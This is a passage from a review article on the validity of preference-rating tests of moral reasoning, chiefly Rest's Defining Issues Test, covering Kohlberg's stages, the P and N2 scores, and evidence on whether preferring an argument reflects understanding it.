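# Validity of preference-rating measures of moral reasoning in humans and language models

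## How tests score people by the moral statements they prefer

Tests of moral reasoning come in two broad kinds. In one, a person hears a moral dilemma, says what someone in it ought to do, and explains why; a trained scorer then classifies the explanation. In the other, the person reads ready-made statements about the dilemma and rates how important each one is. The best-known test of the second kind is the Defining Issues Test (DIT), which the American psychologist James Rest and his co-workers first published in 1974. About half a million people had taken it by 1999. Researchers have since given language models the same sort of test, asked people to rate moral arguments that language models wrote, and asked language models to rate moral text. A preference rating is a score that someone gives to a ready-made statement and that a researcher uses to infer something about the rater or the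 statement's author.

Suppose a respondent reads twelve statements about a man who might steal food for his starving family, and ranks first the one about laws that stand in the way of people's most basic claims. She may have chosen this statement because she judges laws by principles. But she may only have liked the sentence, which sounds principled, or she may already have approved of the theft and chosen the statement because it seemed to support her view.

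### Kohlberg's stages and his interview

Rest took his idea of what makes moral reasoning better or worse from Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who built his theory on interviews with 72 boys from Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16. In Kohlberg's most famous dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist is charging $2,000 for a drug that might save her, ten times what it costs him. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the money, so he breaks into the shop and steals the drug. The question is whether he should have done that.

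Kohlberg cared far more about the reasons people gave than about their verdicts, and he sorted those reasons into six stages on three levels. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) describes the stages with examples. At the preconventional level, acting rightly means obeying powerful authorities and escaping punishment (Stage 1) or serving one's own interests, partly through fair deals with others (Stage 2). A child at this level may say that stealing is bad "because you'll get punished". At the conventional level, people want to have good motives and live up to what family and community expect (Stage 3), or to maintain social order by obeying laws and doing their duty (Stage 4). A respondent at this level may object to stealing because society would collapse if everybody broke the law whenever they felt they had a good reason.

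At the third level, postconventional reasoning, people start from principles they can use to judge laws and customs. Stage 5 respondents appeal to basic rights and to democratic ways of changing unfair laws. Stage 6 reasoning rests on universal principles of justice that an impartial person would accept without knowing which role in the dilemma they would fill. One young man defended Heinz at this level by saying that "Life is more important than property" and that the same would hold for a stranger's life.

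People at different stages can use the same words, which matters for any test that uses ready-made statements. "It's against the law" is a Stage 1 answer from a child who can add only that thieves go to jail, but a Stage 4 answer from someone who can explain what laws do for a society. People at Stage 4 and Stage 5 both talk about a "right to life", but those at Stage 4 base it on the authority of the Bible or their own group. As Crain reports, Kohlberg therefore insisted that scorers should not place anyone at Stage 5 based on verbal labels. His interviewers kept asking whether Heinz had a right to the drug, whether he was violating the druggist's rights, and what sentence the judge should give him.

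Scoring the answers takes skill and time. The manual by Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues (1987), *The Measurement of Moral Judgement, Volume II*, covers three equivalent forms of the interview and has separate criteria for answers about life, law, morality and conscience, punishment, contract, and authority. The scorer works through four layers of classification, holding some part of the content constant at each, until only an abstract description of the reasoning is left. For instance, the scorer has to separate an appeal to law and order into the norm the speaker cites, the value behind it and the stage at which the speaker reasons about it. The scorer then assigns the speaker a major stage and sometimes a minor one. Researchers also have to check that independent scorers agree. By the mid-1980s Kohlberg had stopped scoring anyone at Stage 6, partly because he and others were not finding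 people who consistently reasoned at that stage.

### What a respondent does on the DIT

Rest wanted a test that didn't need a scorer. Kohlberg supported the project and was amused by it. Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997) recall in *Alchemy and Beyond* that he compared it to alchemy, because getting developmental scores from ratings and rankings alone seemed too good to be true.

The original DIT has six dilemmas, Heinz among them. The 1999 revision, DIT2, has five and takes 30 to 45 minutes. For each dilemma the respondent does four things:

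1. She reads a story of about a paragraph. In the sample that Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) print in *DIT2*, Mustaq Singh's family is starving during a famine in northern India, and he thinks about stealing food from a rich man who is hoarding it until the price rises.
2. She says what the character should do, in this sample on a seven-point scale from strongly favouring the theft to strongly disfavouring it.
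3. She rates 12 short questions, or items, for their importance to the decision, from 1 (great) to 5 (none).
4. She picks the four most important items and ranks them.

Both main scores depend on which items she rates and ranks highly, not on which action she chooses. Most items represent one of three ways of thinking: personal interests (Kohlberg's Stages 2 and 3), maintaining norms (Stage 4) and postconventional thinking (Stages 5 and 6). Rest's group had by then regrouped Kohlberg's stages into these three. A few items serve other purposes, such as the lofty-sounding but meaningless ones included to detect people who choose items by how they sound.

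Each item is deliberately written as a fragment of an argument. One item in the famine story, "What values are going to be the basis for social cooperation?", neither supports nor opposes the theft. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) explains this design using schemas, general structures of knowledge in long-term memory that people use to make sense of new information. A fragment states just enough of a line of thought to activate a moral schema the respondent already has, but too little to teach her a new one, so she has to fill in the rest. She rates an item highly if it makes sense to her and fits the schema she prefers, and passes over it if it strikes her as senseless or simplistic. Rest and colleagues call the DIT "a 'projective test'" in this respect.

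They also trusted recognition over explanation because people often cannot report how they reach a judgment. An interview may therefore miss moral knowledge that a person uses but cannot put into words.

Short items also have a drawback. A respondent who has the schema will complete the fragment and value it for what it implies, but nothing in the procedure shows that she did. An interviewer who hears "right to life" can ask what the speaker means, whereas the DIT researcher has only a tick beside the kind of phrase that Kohlberg did not want scorers to take at face value. Rest and his colleagues knew this, so they validated the scores statistically, over many respondents, rather than answer by answer.

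### The P score

The older of the two main scores is the P score, the weighted share of a respondent's top four ranks that goes to postconventional items (the P stands for "principled"). A postconventional item in first place earns 4 points, in second place 3, in third 2 and in fourth 1. Items of any other kind earn nothing. Each dilemma thus offers 10 points, and

*P = 100 × points earned ÷ (10 × number of dilemmas).*

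The table below shows how an imaginary respondent might respond to the famine story. The published sample has no key to the items, so the sorting follows the definitions of the three schemas and is only an illustration. The ratings are reversed so that 5 means "great importance", and the table omits four items that affect neither score in this example.

| Item, in paraphrase | Kind | Importance | Rank | Points |
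|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12. Do laws obstruct people's most basic claims? | Postconventional | 5 | 1st | 4 |
| 2. Wouldn't any loving father steal? | Personal interests | 4 | 2nd | 0 |
| 7. Which values will social cooperation rest on? | Postconventional | 4 | 3rd | 2 |
| 3. Shouldn't people uphold the law? | Maintaining norms | 4 | 4th | 0 |
| 11. Would theft do more good overall? | Postconventional | 3 | none | 0 |
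| 6. Is he stealing for himself or his family? | Personal interests | 2 | none | 0 |
| 1. Is he brave enough to risk it? | Personal interests | 1 | none | 0 |
| 9. Does the greedy man deserve it? | Personal interests | 1 | none | 0 |

She earns 6 points out of 10, which gives her a P score of 60 on this dilemma. If she earned 6 points on each of the five dilemmas, her P score for the whole test would also be 60.

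Interpreting that number requires knowing what score a respondent would get by chance. Suppose she picks and ranks four of the twelve items at random. If three of the twelve are postconventional, each rank has a 3 in 12 chance of going to one of them, so the expected score is (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × 3/12 = 2.5 points, or 25 per cent. With four postconventional items, the expected score is 33.3 per cent. The maximum score also differs. It is 100 per cent with four postconventional items but only 90 with three, because the respondent earns 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 points for her top three ranks and has to give the fourth to another kind of item. A score of 60 is therefore 35 points above chance and 30 below the maximum on a dilemma with three postconventional items, and about 27 above chance and 40 below the maximum on a dilemma with four. Anyone who compares scores from different selections of dilemmas needs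 to correct for these differences.

On the original six-dilemma test, the highest possible P score is 95, or 57 points out of 60. The test would have that maximum, and a chance score of about 29, if three dilemmas had three postconventional items and three had four. In the first DIT2 study, whose respondents took both tests, ninth-graders had a mean P score of 23.0 on the original test and new college students 28.7. Careless marking cannot explain the ninth-graders' below-chance average, so they must have preferred the other items, as a developmental theory predicts. An individual score in the high twenties is hard to interpret, because a respondent with thoroughly mixed views and one who never read the items could both get it.

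### The N2 score

The P score discards information because it ignores the ratings and treats all lower-stage items alike. Rest's group spent years looking for a better index, but most of what they tried did worse. Jean Evens used more than 58,000 completed tests to derive dozens of indexes with statistically estimated weights for each item, and all of them performed worse than the P score.

A study of an ethics programme for dental students showed that P scores do not capture some kinds of progress. About half of the students gained on postconventional items and lost on Stage 4. The other half moved from Stages 2 and 3 towards Stage 4. They had learned to reject simplistic reasons but had not yet taken up principled ones, so their P scores barely changed. Georg Lind, a German psychologist who later designed his own test, had already noticed in the 1970s that the gap between people's ratings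 of high-stage and low-stage items widens with education.

N2, which *Alchemy and Beyond* introduced in 1997, adds that gap to the P score:

*N2 = P + 3 × (mean rating of Stage 5–6 items − mean rating of Stage 2–3 items) ÷ standard deviation of the respondent's ratings of all those items.*

Dividing by the standard deviation of a person's ratings, which measures how widely they spread, corrects for the tendency of some people to use only the middle of a scale and others to use its ends. The calculation leaves out Stage 4 ratings. A final rescaling gives N2 the same mean and standard deviation as P in a reference sample of 1,115 people, so the two scores can be compared.

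The respondent in the table gave the three postconventional items a mean rating of 4 and the four personal-interest items a mean rating of 2. The standard deviation of her seven ratings is 1.57. Her ratings component is (4 − 2) ÷ 1.57 = 1.27, and three times that is 3.8.

The tripled ratings component seems to be added to P measured in average points per dilemma, from 0 to 10, rather than in per cent. Rest and colleagues chose the weight of three because the ratings component has about a third of the standard deviation of the P scores, so tripling it gives the two parts equal weight. In the groups they studied, P in per cent typically has a standard deviation above 10, which is too large to be three times that of the ratings component, since that component can hardly go beyond 2 in either direction for anybody. The correlations they report also fit the ten-point scale. N2 correlates at about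 .95 with P, as equal weights would produce, whereas with P in per cent the two would be almost identical. On the ten-point scale, the respondent's N2 before rescaling is 6 + 3.8 = 9.8.

A second respondent might give the same four ranks and the same ratings for the postconventional items, but find the personal-interest items nearly as important and rate them 4, 4, 4 and 3. Her mean ratings for the two groups of items would differ by only 0.25, her ratings component would be 0.36, and her N2 before rescaling would be 7.1. Her P score would still be 60, so only N2 would distinguish her from the first respondent.

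Across four teaching programmes with 502 participants in total, N2 detected the change from before to after more clearly than P did (*t* = 13.94 against 11.20). Some of that advantage was built in, because the 502 included the dental students whose data had suggested the index, but N2 also did better in each of the other three programmes. N2 was also better at detecting differences between groups, but it was hardly closer to measuring understanding, since its correlation with a separate test of moral comprehension was .69, against .67 for P.

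Calculating N2 requires both ratings and ranks, which the full original test and its three-dilemma short form both provide. The bDIT, a short multiple-choice version for behavioural and brain-imaging studies, does not produce an N2 score. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *Behavioral DIT (bDIT)* page describes the bDIT's P score as "only a crude proxy" for the original.

### Four terms for judging such a score

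A test can give precise, repeatable scores and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the attribute it is named after. Rest's group set out several criteria for the DIT. Scores should rise with age and education, increase in the same people over the years, correlate with measures of moral understanding, respond to teaching, and bear some relation to conduct and political attitudes. The test should also be reliable. By these criteria, high P scores among doctoral students in moral philosophy support the test's validity, though it would be in doubt if twelve-year-olds also scored high.

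The checklist is not enough, because philosophy students also have large vocabularies. The DIT also needs incremental validity, which means predicting something that other measures don't already predict. It would have this if, among people with equal verbal ability, those with higher DIT scores were better at judging what a moral argument means. In the DIT2 study, Rest and colleagues tested whether N2 scores predicted anything beyond ideology. The scores correlated .50 with support for civil liberties, and .51 after controls for religious fundamentalism and political conservatism.

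Comparisons between groups also require measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to the underlying attribute in the same way in both groups. Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning development*, compiled DIT2 results from 73,740 people and found that women had higher postconventional and N2 scores than men at every education level and in every age group. If the test is invariant, women on average give postconventional considerations more weight. Otherwise, some items may appeal more to women than to men who reason in the same way, and the difference in scores could exaggerate a difference in reasoning or appear where there is none.

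Another problem is the style confound, a difference in length, vocabulary, tone or layout that varies with the quality of the reasoning and could explain the ratings instead. In the famine items, for example, the three that look postconventional are similar in length to the four personal-interest ones, averaging about 13 words against 14 to 15. But the personal-interest items are all about Mustaq Singh, a loving father, or a greedy rich man, while the postconventional ones are about values, society and "everybody concerned", and mention no one in the story. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because principles are general. Still, a respondent who prefers impersonal, abstract sentences could produce the same four ranks as one who understands the principle behind them.

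## Preferring, understanding and producing a moral argument

A person can prefer, understand or produce a moral argument. She prefers it when she rates or ranks it above other ready-made arguments. Researchers check whether she understands it with a comprehension task, in which she paraphrases the argument, recalls it later or matches it with a restatement. She produces it when she gives it as her own reason without having been shown it. Kohlberg's interview is a production task, whereas the DIT records only preferences.

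Narvaez and Gleason (2007), in *The Relation of Moral Judgment Development and Educational Experience to Recall*, used a story that can show how a person might prefer a moral argument without being able to understand or produce it. In the story, Cindy urges her friend Sara to join a protest at a plant that makes napalm, although the protesters will be trespassing. Cindy argues that people in government "have power only as long as we give them the power", which the researchers classify as a Stage 5 argument.

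A reader might rank Cindy's sentence first because it sounds stirring, but explain it as meaning that governments are powerful and it is wise to be careful of them. She prefers the argument, but she doesn't understand it and would never have thought of it herself. A man who believes that God appoints rulers might accurately explain Cindy's view that citizens grant power to their rulers and can take it back, yet rank her sentence last and never make the argument himself in an interview. Finally, a student might recite from a civics lesson that government rests on the consent of the governed, but fail to notice the same idea in Cindy's words and rank her sentence below one about losing a friend, although a persistent interviewer would probably discover that the student was reciting.

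### Rest's experiments on preference and comprehension

The research that led to the DIT directly compared preferring, understanding and producing moral arguments. In 1969 Rest, Elliot Turiel and Kohlberg had people rate moral arguments from different stages, and the participants favoured the higher-stage ones. Nisan and Koriat (1989) cite this result to support the idea that people have an internal criterion for comparing justifications, which may be Kohlberg's order of stages.

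Rest's dissertation research, published in 1973, added a test of whether people understood what they were rating. Narvaez and Bock (2002) describe the procedure in *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement*. Rest wrote statements typical of each stage and tested comprehension by asking participants to restate and evaluate each one. Participants then rated and ranked the statements by how convincing they found them. Rest compared both results with the stages at which the same people reasoned spontaneously in a Kohlberg interview.

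A paraphrase had to preserve both the verdict in a statement and the reason for it. Crain (1985), in *Theories of Development*, cites Rest's study for an example of a Stage 1 argument in favour of the theft: Heinz may steal the drug because he asked first, it wasn't anything big, and "he won't get punished". Someone who restated this as "Heinz should save his wife" would have left out all three reasons.

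Comprehension was cumulative. Participants who understood one statement from a stage also understood the others from that stage and all those from lower stages. They could understand some statements above the stage they mostly used in the interview, but had more trouble the higher the stage. They produced some reasoning at the highest stage they understood. They also found higher-stage statements more convincing than lower-stage ones, in the order Kohlberg's theory predicts.

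*Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001) summarises other early experiments with similar results. People preferred reasoning from above their own stage and rejected reasoning from below it, but they could accurately paraphrase reasoning no more than one stage above their own. Walker and colleagues objected in 1984 that the higher-stage statements might also have been written in more complex language, though they still found the pattern when they controlled for this.

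It is not entirely clear how far preference develops before comprehension. Narvaez and Bock report that Rest's participants "preferred the highest stage they could comprehend". If that were exactly right, preference would be an excellent substitute for comprehension, because the highest stage a person liked would also be the highest she understood. But they also report Rest's conclusion that development towards a new stage begins with a preference for its statements, continues with comprehension and ends with spontaneous production. On that account, some people like arguments that they don't yet understand. Both descriptions could be roughly true if understanding develops gradually. A participant might understand enough of a Stage 5 statement to find it convincing, but still paraphrase it in a way that a scorer would put at Stage 4.

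Participants found the comprehension task so demanding that Rest dropped it and developed the DIT from the preference task. This removed the only step that required people to show they understood the statements they were rating.

Preference ratings can rank people incorrectly by understanding if preference exceeds understanding by more in some people than in others. If everyone preferred arguments exactly one stage above the highest they could explain, their preferences would overstate their understanding but still put them in the right order. But two students may both be able to explain arguments up to Stage 4 and no further. If one enjoys abstract language and the other distrusts it, the first may give most of her top ranks to postconventional items and the second very few. Their P scores would then differ widely although they understand the same arguments.

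A respondent can rank an advanced argument first by elimination. If she has outgrown appeals to punishment and personal gain, she may mark those items down and leave the top places to statements she can't follow. Boom and colleagues mention a 1989 analysis in which Boom and Molenaar found that people rated DIT statements from below their own stage consistently, but not statements from above it. The effects were weak, and by 2001 nobody had replicated them. A respondent who ranks by elimination deserves some credit for seeing what is wrong with simpler reasons, but her P score would imply a grasp of principles that she may not have.

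### The argument from tacit knowledge

Rest's group at the University of Minnesota did not consider it a defect that people prefer more advanced moral arguments than they can explain. They thought explanations were the poorer evidence, because people cannot observe the mental operations behind their moral judgments and much of their moral knowledge is tacit, meaning that they can use it but not put it into words. In their view, interviews therefore underestimate what people know, and a recognition task can reveal knowledge that an interviewer misses.

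The claim about mental operations has wide support in psychology. Rest and colleagues add that, in moral interviews, Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, while those of Carol Gilligan, who had accused Kohlberg's theory of sexism, sounded like gender feminists. Youniss and Yates's interviewees said they didn't deliberate about their moral actions at all. Rest and colleagues suspect that people who are asked to explain their judgments repeat what they think psychologists are saying, and that psychologists then quote the answers that agree with their own theories.

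That warning is fair, but selective quotation would be the psychologists' fault and would not show what respondents can observe in themselves. Rest and colleagues also accept that people can report the products of their thinking, and the reason someone gives for a verdict may be one of those products. Their objection is strongest against Kohlberg's own claims, since he thought explanations directly revealed the operations of moral thought and once called the scoring of interviews "relatively error-free". The objection is much weaker when the interview is used only to test whether a person can state and defend a justification.

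Limited self-knowledge is a problem for ratings too. A DIT respondent reports how important each consideration is to a decision, but she may be wrong if she cannot observe her own mental operations. Rest and colleagues assume that the schemas behind her ratings also guide her decisions outside the test. This may be true, but the limits of introspection are not evidence for it.

Rest and colleagues compare moral reasoning with grammar to show that knowledge can be tacit. A three-year-old cannot state the grammatical rules of her language, but it would be absurd to conclude that she doesn't know the language. Narvaez and Bock add the example of a world-class athlete who fails as a youth coach because he can't turn his skill into instructions.

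These cases of tacit knowledge are convincing because the child and the athlete show what they know by using it successfully. The child speaks and understands sentences she has never heard before, and the athlete wins. The moral equivalent would be a person who can't state a principle but applies it consistently across cases. On the DIT, respondents instead rate the importance of items, and the postconventional items are fragments of the principles themselves. This is a poor test of tacit knowledge, just as asking a child which parts of a grammar textbook she finds important would be a poor test of her grammar.

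There is good evidence that interviews give people too little credit. Participants in Rest's 1973 study could paraphrase arguments from above the stage they mostly used in the interview. Paraphrasing also requires putting an argument into words, so they were able to express these arguments once somebody had supplied them. An interview can thus miss about a stage's worth of understanding, and it may miss more in inarticulate people. Narvaez and Gleason point out that a high interview score requires skills of articulation and persuasion that are found almost exclusively in highly educated people with specialised knowledge.

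Rest and colleagues also cite the rarity of postconventional scores in interviews, both in the United States and elsewhere. But these scores are too low only if more people have postconventional understanding than the interviews indicate, which is the point in dispute.

The remaining claim is that a recognition task can reveal what people know tacitly. Rest and colleagues give the example that few of us could produce our telephone number from ten years ago, but we might well pick it out of a list of five. An old directory could confirm that choice, but there is no comparable way to check whether a DIT respondent has recognised her own way of thinking in an item or merely likes the sound of it. Rest's group conceded the general point that problems with interviews do not by themselves establish the validity of the DIT, which needs evidence of its own.

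### Tacit understanding or a prestigious phrase

An experiment that Rest and colleagues cite in their own support shows how easily people can like something without understanding it. In 1980 Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed irregular polygons at people too quickly for them to notice consciously. The participants could not recognise the shapes afterwards, but they liked them better than new ones and couldn't explain why. This shows that a preference can come from a process people are unaware of. But the participants liked the shapes because they had been exposed to them, which required no understanding, since an irregular polygon has no meaning to understand.

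If exposure makes polygons attractive, it could do the same for moral language. Someone who has spent years at university has heard many phrases about basic rights and social cooperation. She might come to prefer them, and her P score would then rise with each year of education even if her understanding did not. Like a person with tacit moral knowledge, she would be unable to explain her preference.

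We therefore cannot tell from her DIT rankings which of the two she is, but other behaviour might show it. A person who tacitly understands that authority depends on consent should be able to apply the idea to an unfamiliar case, such as a club treasurer who ignores the members' votes. She should also recognise the idea in plain words and be unimpressed by grand but meaningless sentences, such as those the DIT includes. Someone who merely likes prestigious phrases would have no particular advantage in the treasurer case, and the idea would lose its appeal for her when put in plain words.

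Response times are less helpful. Narvaez and Bock predict that people take longer over an item that does not fit the schema the dilemma has activated, and cite a 2001 study by Narvaez and colleagues that found this. This is decent evidence that respondents don't tick at random. However, people also read familiar phrases faster, so a respondent who had often heard the language of rights might rate items that use it quickly without understanding them any better.

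Preference must depend on something besides a person's level of understanding, which is a further difficulty with treating it as an early form of understanding. Narvaez and Bock place the three performances on one scale, with preference at the bottom, comprehension in the middle and production at the top. If this scale were a complete account, people who understood an advanced argument would already prefer it. But Narvaez and Bock also report that Lawrence found in 1987 that fundamentalist seminarians had access to postconventional thinking and set it aside, choosing norm-based statements that fitted their religious beliefs. Their low P scores reflected what they believed and were weak evidence of what they could understand.

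### Evidence from comprehension and recall

Besides arguing from cognitive science, Rest's group reported correlations in the .60s between P scores and moral comprehension, including the .67 mentioned earlier. These correlations are strong evidence that preference and understanding are related, but the two measures share only 36 to 48 per cent of their variance, which leaves them well short of interchangeable.

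Some of that overlap may come from education, which raises DIT scores and presumably comprehension scores too. Suppose the two tests correlate .65 with each other and each correlates .60 with years of schooling. Among people with equal schooling, the correlation between the tests would then fall to about .45, which is still substantial. The .60 is an assumption, but it is plausible for the DIT because education accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variance in DIT scores in samples of mixed background.

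Recall tests offer a different way to check whether people understand a moral argument. Readers rebuild a text from what they already know rather than storing it word for word, so they are likely to forget or distort an argument they can't make sense of. In a 1998 study, Narvaez asked eighth-graders and college students to recall moral stories. Those with higher moral judgment scores remembered more of the high-level arguments, and they also "recalled" more high-level arguments that the stories had never contained. These invented arguments are stronger evidence of understanding because readers couldn't have copied them from the stories, as they could an impressive phrase they didn't understand.

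Narvaez and Gleason's experiment also took account of age and education. They tested 37 psychology undergraduates, 34 students at a Lutheran seminary and 16 graduate students in philosophy or political science. Everyone read five texts. One was a story with no moral content about a man's gruelling week. Two were moral stories, one about Sara and the protest and one about a poor woman whose insurance company overpays her. The other two were newspaper pieces, an editorial on euthanasia and a report about a man who confessed to murder after 20 years. The researchers had written arguments from several stages into the moral stories and identified others in the newspaper texts. Eight of the 47 arguments were at Stage 5.

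The participants then handed the texts back, described the main events from memory and said what the protagonists had considered in making their decisions. They took the DIT last, so that its items could not prompt their recall. Scorers gave credit for the gist of an argument. The table shows recall of Stage 1 and Stage 5 arguments in standard deviations above or below the average of all participants.

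| Group | Mean P score | Share of non-moral story recalled | Stage 1 recall | Stage 5 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 43.8 | 42% | 0.43 | −0.45 |
| Seminarians | 51.6 | 40% | −0.24 | 0.02 |
| Graduate students | 62.0 | 43% | −0.49 | 0.93 |

The three groups differed in which kinds of moral argument they remembered. The undergraduates remembered Stage 1 arguments better than the other two groups did, so the graduate students did not remember more of everything in the moral texts. Nor did the graduate students simply have better memories, since all three groups remembered the non-moral story about equally well.

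The crucial result is that individuals with higher P scores recalled more Stage 5 arguments even when age, educational group and recall of the non-moral story were held constant (*F* = 21.21, *p* < .001). P scores accounted for 21 per cent of the variance left unexplained by the other variables, which corresponds to a correlation of about .46. The relation was stronger for the moral stories (17 per cent) than for the newspaper texts (8 per cent). It was barely detectable for Stage 4 arguments (5 per cent).

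This is the best evidence here that a high P score goes with a better grasp of postconventional arguments, and that the connection isn't just a by-product of age or schooling. But it doesn't separate understanding from sensitivity to phrases. In the story, Sara agrees that breaking the law is sometimes right if it draws attention to "some moral outrage". Narvaez and Gleason's example of an answer that earned credit for this argument is that Sara didn't think it was a moral outrage, so it wasn't right to protest. The answer may show understanding, because it treats moral outrage as a condition for justified protest. But it also repeats the most striking phrase in the passage and leaves out the part about drawing attention to a wrong. People who are sensitive to such phrases might both rank them highly on the DIT and remember them from a story, which would make the two scores correlate.

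Verbal ability could have a similar effect, and the researchers did not measure it. Their control text was a simple story about somebody's week, which takes little skill with abstract prose to remember. The euthanasia editorial, which supplied half the Stage 5 arguments, requires much more. An equally abstract text on a nonmoral subject would have been a better control. If P scores had predicted recall of that text just as well, reading ability would have been a more likely explanation than moral understanding.

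### Why people reach higher levels on the DIT than in interviews

Interviewers seldom hear enough Stage 5 reasoning to score it and almost never hear Stage 6, while postconventional preferences are common on the DIT. Some of this difference comes from the scoring methods. A few scattered Stage 5 remarks won't change the major stage that an interview scorer assigns, whereas a single postconventional item among the top four raises the P score. Random ranking would produce a P score of about 29, so the average of 43.8 among Narvaez and Gleason's undergraduates may reflect less principled reasoning than it appears to.

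The two methods also define the top level differently. Kohlberg modelled Stage 6 on Rawls's theory of justice. Rest's group later defined postconventional thinking much more broadly, as an appeal to shared ideals that are open to scrutiny. Nearly every modern moral philosopher, conservative or liberal, meets this definition, and more people will meet it than Kohlberg's, whichever test is used.

The rest of the difference comes from the task. Narvaez and Bock explain it with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range between what a learner can do alone and with help. An interviewer gives no help with the argument, so the interview measures what people have fully mastered. The DIT supplies part of the argument in print, so it can detect understanding that is still forming. Narvaez and Bock consider this more useful to know, because most people act most of the time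 without explaining themselves. They also argue that the DIT supports the upper end of Kohlberg's theory better than his own interview does. Kohlberg had defined the whole sequence of stages from the standpoint of the highest ones, so it was awkward for him that hardly anybody seemed to reach them.

The less flattering explanation is that the DIT makes postconventional reasoning look common because its items supply the vocabulary. Few people can construct a principled argument themselves, but many can see that a question about the basis of social cooperation sounds weightier than one about a greedy rich man. On this view, the interview results are roughly right, and the DIT's higher rates of postconventional reasoning cannot support Kohlberg's theory until someone shows that the people who choose these items understand them.

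Rest's 1973 experiment suggests that each explanation holds for some people. Suppose two women get the same P score on the DIT because both favour Stage 5 statements. One reasons mostly at Stage 4 in an interview. Rest's participants could sometimes accurately paraphrase statements one stage above their own, so her preference may well rest on an understanding that the interview missed. The other reasons mostly at Stage 3. If the limit of about one stage holds for her, she can explain a Stage 4 argument at best, and she favours Stage 5 statements that she couldn't put into her own words. She may understand them tacitly, or she may like how they sound.

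## Evidence that the Defining Issues Test measures moral development

Rest's group validated the DIT by studying patterns in its scores across many people. Their DIT2 paper sets out seven validity criteria and summarises about 25 years of research on the original DIT.

Some of the same results could also occur if people merely learned to prefer educated phrasing. The table lists the evidence on each criterion and whether this preference would also produce it. Effect sizes are gains in standard deviations.

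| Criterion | Evidence from the original DIT | Would a taste for educated phrasing produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores differ by age and education | Education accounts for 30–50% of the variance in mixed samples | Yes |
| Scores rise in the same people over time | Effect size of 0.80 from freshman to senior year (755 students) | Yes |
| Scores go with moral comprehension | Correlations in the .60s | Only in part |
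| Scores respond to moral education | Effect size of 0.41 after dilemma discussion, 0.09 in comparison groups | Probably |
| Scores go with conduct | 32 of 47 measures statistically significant | Not directly |
| Scores go with political attitudes | Correlations of .40 to .60 | Possibly |
| Scores are reliable | Coefficients in the upper .70s to low .80s | Yes |

### Education, growth and reliability

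Differences between educational groups are weak evidence, because education would also give people a taste for statements that sound academic. Studies that follow the same people rule out the possibility that college merely selects students who already have high scores. In one such study, which Rest and colleagues reanalysed, 263 students rose from a mean P score of 35.8 as freshmen to 45.8 as seniors. Ten points on the P score equal one rank point per dilemma, as if each student had moved one postconventional item from third place to second in every story. The students' preferences did change, but they had also spent those years listening to academic talk.

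As part of a ten-year study, Deborah Deemer interviewed people who had first been tested in high school and coded how stimulating their lives had been since. Their P scores correlated .52 with the amount of schooling they had completed and .66 with the richness of their social environment, so the growth doesn't come from schooling alone. But someone with well-read friends will pick up their vocabulary as well as their ideas, and either could raise her score.

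The test's reliability means that its parts give consistent results and that people get similar scores when they take it again. This doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because tastes can be as stable as abilities.

### Comprehension, teaching and conduct

The comprehension results are stronger evidence, since liking a sentence does not help a person understand it. However, the correlations are not always in the .60s. Rest and colleagues found a correlation of only .34 in a sample of 96 people aged 25 to 28, who differed less from one another than the original respondents did.

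Teaching studies could show whether gains on the DIT reflect better moral reasoning or just familiarity with moral language, if researchers knew exactly what students had learned. The comparison groups gained only 0.09, which shows that retaking the test and getting older contribute little. But students in a typical programme discuss dilemmas with each other and a teacher, so they practise both the arguments and the language used to make them. A student who learned only to favour the word "rights" might still gain on the DIT.

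The dental students' shift from personal-interest items towards Stage 4 items is harder to explain this way. If the course had only taught them to prefer lofty sentences, they should have moved to the loftiest items. Instead they moved to the next kind of reasoning, as a developmental theory predicts. This isn't decisive, because they may have learned that personal reasons sound unprofessional, but it is stronger evidence than another rise in P would have been.

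Conduct should be the best test of whether the Defining Issues Test (DIT) measures moral development, because merely preferring certain sentences gives people no reason to behave better. DIT scores were significantly related to 32 of 47 measures of conduct, whereas chance alone would produce about two or three significant results at the 5 per cent level. But this count doesn't show how strong the relations are or what else might explain them.

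The correlations in the ten-year study leave most of the variance unexplained and may partly reflect education. Rest and colleagues report that P scores correlated .32 with community involvement and .39 with civic responsibility, which amounts to 10 and 15 per cent of the variance. Their third "prosocial" indicator, occupational prestige (.38), measures social success and depends heavily on education. If we make the modest assumption that schooling correlated .30 with community involvement, the .32 would fall to about .20 among people with equal schooling.

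Rest and colleagues argue that no other variable accounts as well for all seven findings together. This is a sound way to validate a test if rival explanations would not predict the same findings. The findings on education, growth over time and reliability add little here, however many studies confirm them, because a preference for educated phrasing would produce the same results. The evidence against that explanation comes mostly from the findings on comprehension and conduct, with some from the teaching studies.

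General reviews of the DIT's quality also leave open whether it measures moral development. In *To kill or not to kill*, Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 validation studies of measures of life-and-death moral decisions, seven of which used some version of the DIT. They judged the DIT psychometrically sound but too narrow in scope to be a "gold standard". Their checklist credits a test with construct validity when its relations with other measures match its users' predictions, and they lowered the required share of successful predictions from 75 to 50 per cent. A test can meet that standard even if the predictions would also have come true for a different reason.

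### What N2 and the DIT2 improved

Comparing the P score with N2, the index that replaced it, is another way to check the test's validity. If N2 measures moral understanding more closely, it should improve most on the P score for criteria that a preference for certain phrasing can't easily explain. Rest and colleagues combined their earlier studies and compared the two indexes using effect sizes based on correlations.

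| Criterion | P | N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to teaching | .23 | .31 |
| Differences between educational groups | .85 | 1.29 |
| Gains over time | .76 | .99 |
| Stimulating life experience | .67 | .66 |
| Moral comprehension | .63 | .65 |
| Prosocial behaviour | .38 | .41 |
| Civil-libertarian attitudes | .66 | .62 |

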